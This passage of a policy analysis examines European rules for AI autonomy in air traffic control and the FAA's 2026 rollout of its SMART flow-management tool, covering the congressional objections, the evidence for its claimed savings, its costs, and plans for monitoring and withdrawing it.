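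The FAA regulates American air traffic control and also runs most of it. Its Air Traffic Organization operates the service, and a separate office oversees safety. This could speed up approval, because both offices can examine the same data from an early stage. But both answer to an administrator who is also responsible for staffing, delays and the budget, so an outside review of the evidence would be more useful in the US than in countries where the regulator and provider are separate. So far, the FAA's most prominent new AI system, SMART, only supports flow management.

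ICAO does not appear to have adopted levels or specifications for AI in air traffic control. Its website hosts EASA presentations and papers on the subject, which are easy to mistake for ICAO policy. In the September paper, EASA says it is not asking other countries to copy its model unchanged. ICAO's general rules require a safety assessment before any significant change to an air traffic control system, which would include introducing an AI agent.

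### Too strict or too permissive

Pilots' organisations have argued most clearly that EASA's proposals allow too much autonomy. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority". It warned against any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. ECA and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, likewise call for people to keep full control and accountability in their joint paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). On this view, regulators should approve nothing above Level 1B, although NPA 2025-07 already covers Level 2.

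The ECA also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and says "black boxes" that nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA says its framework does not lower safety expectations, but the agency would accept a neural network whose exact reasoning no one can follow if other evidence were strong enough. The two disagree most directly about the proposed safety credit, which would let a beneficial AI system meet a lower assurance level than its possible failures would otherwise require.

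Critics on the other side worry about cost, and Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concern that the demands could slow development and make the industry less competitive. The box calculation above partly supports this, since a small developer could spend more on showing that its data covers the domain than on building the tool. Strict rules for AI may also encourage developers to choose other methods. EASA noted in its 2023 roadmap that aviation's high standards were pushing some applicants from machine learning back towards knowledge-based AI. That may be no loss in air traffic control, because knowledge-based systems use explicit rules, which are easier to check.

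Aviation professionals fall between these positions, according to an EASA survey (2025). Respondents from across Europe rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, slightly above the midpoint. About two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight. They were concerned about the limits of AI's performance, data protection, accountability, safety and the loss of human skills, and a strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision.

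The two-thirds figure sounds more negative than it is, because as few as one respondent in twelve could have rejected the average scenario. That would be the share if everyone in that group rejected exactly one scenario. If they all rejected every scenario, it would be two-thirds. EASA's announcement does not give the number of respondents or how many were controllers, so the survey is weak evidence of what controllers would accept. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reports that EASA is preparing a broader survey to ask the public whether AI should make recommendations or decisions, and whether people must always be able to intervene.

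Mitchell told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any 3B system before 2050. EASA's September paper gives no such dates, and NPA 2025-07 would provide specifications for Level 2 much sooner. A vendor could then apply before 2035, but would still need evidence that humans can safely oversee its system, which no published trial of a conflict-resolution tool has yet provided.

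## Putting a tool into service

SMART, the planning system the FAA launched in September 2026, serves flow management and does not instruct aircraft. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, it recommends changes to routes and departure times, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Its launch is therefore weak evidence about whether software can do a controller's job. But a provider introducing a tactical tool would face many of the same problems, such as measuring the benefits, gaining the staff's trust and making sure the tool can be switched off.

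In the FAA's material on SMART, "conflict" usually means that more flights plan to use an airport or a piece of airspace than it can handle, not that two aircraft will come too close. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blurred the difference in April when he said, as Travel Tomorrow reported, that the software would let a controller adjust one aircraft's path up to two hours before a conflict. Over two hours, a 10-knot error in an aircraft's speed puts it 20 NM from its predicted position, four times the usual separation minimum. Nobody could reliably predict that far ahead that two particular aircraft would come too close. Forecasting that too many flights will reach a sector in the same hour is much easier.

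### From data to decision

Suppose a sector can take 40 flights an hour, and 46 plan to cross it between five and six in the evening. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the description by Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*:

1. SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts the overload and identifies six flights that could take another route.
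2. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send a recommendation to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
3. The command centre passes it to the facility responsible for the airspace.
4. Managers at that facility accept or decline it. They might decline because the other route leads through a sector that has just lost a controller to illness.
5. If they accept, the six flights take the new route, and controllers keep them apart as they would on any other.

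A bad recommendation has to get past several people before it affects a flight. Their checks take time, which is available in planning but not in tactical control.

Accounts differ slightly on who makes the final decision. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers themselves can ignore the recommendations. Members of Congress have asked whether a controller can still override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it. The FAA does not appear to have answered publicly. It should do so before controllers face a busy evening, because a controller who receives six extra flights needs to know whether they can refuse them.

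### Fifty days from first use to nationwide use

The FAA announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence, a software company, on 22 June. It covers two systems, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will become the command centre's main system for balancing traffic against capacity. SMART, an addition to FMDS, coordinates schedules and routes before departure. The contract runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

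Limited use began on 21 September with flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 American en route centres. Eight weeks earlier, Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). At the launch, nationwide use was due by 2028, according to *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (Willis, 2026). That date may refer to the complete system, so the November extension does not necessarily mean that the FAA finished two years early.

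The lawmakers who wrote to the FAA on 9 October understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider use. Ninety days would have ended on 20 December, but the extension came after 50. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), also lists the formal steps they expected the FAA to have taken:

- An "In-Service Decision", in which a named official approves operational use.
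- A signed safety risk management document.
- Training for the people who will use the tool.
- Notice to the unions that represent them.
- For "high-impact" AI, testing before use and an impact assessment with independent review. A White House budget office memorandum puts AI in traffic control systems in this category.

The FAA could argue that a planning tool is not high-impact, but the lawmakers say it would then have to put that finding in writing. The FAA does not appear to have published any of these documents, so outsiders can't check whether it has completed them all.

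### Whether SMART caused the savings

According to the FAA, SMART helped reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, or 3.6 a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. SMART began with only three airports, so it is fairer to compare its reroutes with those airports' traffic than with all the flights the FAA handles. If the three airports handle about 2,000 flights a day between them, SMART rerouted about one in 550. It rerouted about one in 12,500 of all FAA flights, which number more than 45,000 a day according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

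The average savings of 80 gallons and ten minutes work out to 480 gallons an hour, whereas a Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 an hour in cruise. The FAA may have counted many smaller jets, or included time saved on the ground, where an aircraft burns much less fuel. The reported figures also don't show whether the savings were measured or forecast.

Even accurate measurements would not show that SMART caused the savings. FAA staff rerouted flights around storms and congestion long before SMART existed, so they might have found some of the 180 routes anyway. Managers presumably accepted the reroutes that looked most promising, which raises the average saving. A flight that saves ten minutes by moving to another sector may also delay others there.

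Comparing this autumn with the last would not solve the problem, because a government shutdown disrupted air traffic in autumn 2025 and almost any tool would look effective by comparison. The FAA (2025) planned a temporary 10% cut in flights at 40 busy airports that November, when controllers were working without pay. On 8 November 2025, the FAA recorded 81 staffing triggers, its term for shortages of controllers that affect traffic. A week later, it was recording three or four a day.

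A random trial would be much more informative. Once local managers have agreed to a reroute, the FAA could carry out half of them, chosen at random, and leave the other flights on their original plans. The two groups would then differ only by chance and by the reroute itself. If *σ* is the usual variation in a flight's time around its forecast and *δ* is the saving to be detected, the number of flights needed in each group is about

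n = 16σ² / δ²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real saving, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If *σ* is 15 minutes and *δ* is 10, then *n* is 36. The trial would need 72 flights. At 3.6 flights a day, it would take 20 days, well within the 50 days before the extension. Withholding a reroute would be safe as long as the original plan kept every sector within its capacity. The FAA would have to leave urgent cases out of the trial.

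The FAA would also have to add up the delay to all flights on both the old and the new routes, or it would miss any delay that SMART had moved to other flights. The average delay across the whole region would barely show the savings, because saving 10 minutes per flight on 3.6 of 2,000 flights reduces the average by about one second.

No controlled comparison appears to have been published by early December. The FAA extended SMART to every centre on the same day, which gave up the chance to compare centres with and without it. According to BigGo Finance, the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami centres had received it earlier, but a short period of earlier use at three centres provides little data.

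### The dispute over the launch

According to BigGo Finance, the controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or implementation. Several sources cited in the October letter said frontline staff heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all. The lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until it explained its testing, training and oversight. They also warned of automation bias, especially among overworked staff.

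Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, to review the tool. In their letter, they raised the fear that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", as quoted in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026). *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted the GAO to examine the FAA's safety work, performance measures and deployment plan.

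On 24 November, after the nationwide extension, 24 House Democrats wrote again, asking for answers by 30 November. They said they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated the system, and cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA said it would respond to them directly (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*). No reply appears to be public.

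The FAA defends the tool by saying that people make every decision. "This tool won't manage airspace," Duffy said at the launch, and he has called it essentially "dumb AI". One critic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, he still backed the call for a pause and asked for independently verified testing and feedback from controllers.

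Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, described the technology in the FAA's June announcement as "commercially proven" because major airlines already use it. That is some evidence that the software works, but an airline can judge a route by its effect on its own flights, while the FAA has to consider all flights.

Airlines have been less united than their public statements suggest. In the same announcement, the head of their trade association, Airlines for America, called SMART "an encouraging step forward", and BigGo Finance reports that the chief executives of Delta and American have backed it. But days before the launch, airlines could not get answers to basic questions, including whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), citing Politico. The airlines had also warned that an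 abrupt change could cause unnecessary cancellations. Bedford has had to say that SMART is not meant to "nationalise" airline schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*.

The dispute intensified after 13 November, when a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours. Reuters reported that the resulting cancellations affected an estimated 1.5 million passengers. SMART had gone nationwide three days earlier, but the FAA ruled it out as a cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That is a good reason to doubt any connection, and the timing is not evidence of one.

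The FAA is right that a bad recommendation cannot by itself bring two aircraft together, but it can still overload a sector. Local managers can catch such a recommendation only if they have the training and time to check it, which is what the lawmakers asked about. The fear of hallucination is harder to assess because the FAA has not published which models SMART uses. A model that forecasts traffic from data can be wrong, but it does not invent text as a chatbot can.

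Consulting controllers would have been useful in practice, as well as winning their support. They know which sectors look quiet in the data but are difficult to work, and which reroutes a neighbouring facility usually refuses. The FAA could have replayed traffic from past days with them and asked which of SMART's recommendations they would have declined. Project Bluebird consulted controllers at length just to design its examination. If the reports of retaliation are true, the retaliation is more serious than the lack of consultation, because it also discourages staff from reporting faults.

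### Who pays and who gains

The FAA pays for SMART, but airlines and their passengers receive most of the savings it has reported.

| Gain | Who receives it first | What could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Less fuel and flying time | Airlines | Rerouted flights delay others |
| Less delay | Passengers and airlines | Airlines use the spare capacity for more flights |
| Fewer controller hours or less overtime | The service provider | Rosters stay the same |
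| Lighter workload | Controllers | The provider accepts more traffic |

The 180 flights saved about $62,000 of fuel at $4.31 a gallon, the price BigGo Finance uses. If a minute is worth $100 to an airline, fuel included, then each flight saved $1,000 by saving ten minutes. At 180 flights in 50 days, that comes to about $1.3 million a year. The contract costs an average of $73 million a year, so SMART would have to save ten minutes on about 200 flights a day to cover it.

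That is less than half a percent of American flights. If every region produced reroutes at the Washington rate, the national total would be about 80 a day. Counting passengers' time, at $50 an hour for 100 people on each flight, would add about $830 per flight and lower the number needed to about 110 a day. The contract also pays for FMDS, which the command centre might need even without SMART. If the savings are real, then, the small number of flights so far does not show that SMART is a bad investment.

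Savings on staff would go to the FAA, but SMART does none of a controller's work. To cover the contract from overtime alone, SMART would have to cut the $259 million that the FAA spent on overtime in 2025 by 28%. It could help a little by smoothing peaks in traffic. If a centre opens two extra sectors for two hours every evening, with two controllers in each, spreading the traffic out would save eight controller-hours a day. That equals two shifts, because American controllers spend about four hours of a shift handling traffic. But the centre saves those shifts only if it can predict the quieter evening before it draws up the roster.

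A tactical tool could save more staff time if it let each controller safely handle more aircraft or work in more sectors. In Europe, where airlines pay for air traffic control through charges, part of that saving would eventually lower those charges. In the United States, it would go to the FAA's budget. If the provider counted on savings that did not appear, much of the burden would fall on controllers, because there would be fewer of them to handle the same traffic.

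The provider also pays to run the old and new systems together. SMART works alongside the FAA's existing tools, so the agency has to maintain both, train staff on both and employ the specialists in Washington who review the output. This overlap can last for years if the new system is late, as the Advanced Automation System was. SMART also arrives during a much larger replacement of equipment, so local staff will be learning several new systems at once. The first phase of that replacement will cost about $16 billion, of which Congress has provided $12.5 billion. The Department of Transportation plans to install 612 radars and 27,000 radios by the end of 2028.

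### Recruitment and training

Duffy's remarks in April led to fears that software would replace controllers, though he has since repeatedly denied that it will. Even if the fears are wrong, they could discourage good applicants long before any tool reduces the need for controllers, because someone who applies today hopes for a career of several decades.

A provider can make the same mistake by cutting recruitment in advance. If the FAA hired 500 fewer people a year for two years, expecting software to make up for them, and the software failed, the agency would be 1,000 trainees short. Their replacements would need two to three years to qualify. Hiring too many people for a while costs money, but the provider can adjust through overtime and attrition. It should therefore reduce recruitment only after measuring a saving in working hours over a full year of traffic, including summer storms.

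The contract averages $73 million a year. By comparison, the department's budget request for fiscal 2025 included an extra $43 million to hire and train at least 2,000 controllers, according to NATCA, the controllers' union. The $43 million is an increase in funding, not the full cost of hiring and training.

In training, command centre staff and local managers need to practise declining recommendations, using examples with stale weather data or an overloaded sector on the new route. New traffic managers still need to learn to plan a busy day without SMART, or the FAA will gradually lose the people who could take over from the tool.

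### What to monitor

The lawmakers' questions about metrics, overrides and outages are a good start for a monitoring plan. The table adds possible reasons to suspend a flow management tool.

| What to record | What it can reveal | When to suspend the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Each recommendation, who accepted or declined it, and why | Managers who approve everything, or a facility where the advice is poor | Managers approve bad examples inserted in training |
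| Predicted and actual traffic | Forecasts that are getting worse | Errors exceed the range found in testing |
| Traffic in every sector a reroute affects | Overloads that have moved elsewhere | Overloads become more frequent than without the tool |
| Time and fuel for all affected flights, by airline | Whether there is a net saving, and whether some airlines always lose | An agreed trial period ends without a net saving |
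| Outages and late data | Hidden dependence on one network or supplier | Staff cannot tell that a forecast uses old data |
| Reports from controllers and managers | Problems that the data do not show | Someone reports a credible safety problem, until investigators resolve it |

Forecasts are hard to check once people act on them. If SMART predicts 46 flights in a sector and managers reroute six, only 40 arrive and the forecast looks wrong. Checking only the forecasts that managers didn't act on could bias the result, because managers may have doubted those forecasts. The FAA can compare the forecast with the flight plans as they stood before the reroutes. If it also withholds some reroutes at random, it can see how traffic develops without them.

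A high acceptance rate is as ambiguous here as it is for a tactical tool. Managers' reasons for declining are more useful. If managers keep giving the same reason, the developers probably need to add a data stream or correct a capacity figure.

Someone other than the team that launched the tool should review these records, because the supplier has a contract to protect and the FAA's leaders have staked their reputations on SMART. The GAO could review them, but only after the fact, so the FAA also needs a standing group that includes controllers and has the power to suspend the tool.

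### How to withdraw a tool

SMART should be easy to withdraw at present because the older systems still work. The FAA would need to name the official on each shift who can suspend it, then take these steps:

1. Stop sending new recommendations and tell every facility and airline that the tool is off.
2. Leave aircraft that are already flying on their new routes, unless a controller needs to change them.
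3. Review the flights that have not yet departed. Changing them all back at once could recreate the overload that the reroutes prevented.
4. Return to the older tools, with enough specialists on duty to plan by hand, and reduce traffic if they cannot keep up.
5. Preserve the data and the software version for investigators, and bring the tool back only after someone independent has tested the correction.

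With a tactical tool, the first step would have to be a fallback that keeps aircraft separated while controllers take over.

Withdrawal will become harder as the FAA comes to depend on SMART. Once FMDS replaces the command centre's older system, SMART's specialists may have no familiar system to return to. SMART is also supposed to help plan traffic months ahead, up to six according to Flying. Suppose airlines schedule 64 arrivals an hour at an airport because SMART makes that many possible, but only 60 can land without it. If the FAA switches SMART off, the queue grows by four aircraft every hour. After five hours, 20 are waiting and each new arrival faces a 20-minute delay. The delays would recur every day until the airlines changed their schedules.

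The FAA can limit this dependence by keeping the older system until SMART has been in use for at least one winter and one summer. It can also stop airlines from scheduling flights that only SMART makes possible until the FAA has shown that it can manage without the tool. It could also switch SMART off on a few randomly chosen days each month. Staff would keep their skills, the FAA would find faults in the fallback on an ordinary day, and it could compare days with and without SMART, which its current figures don't allow.
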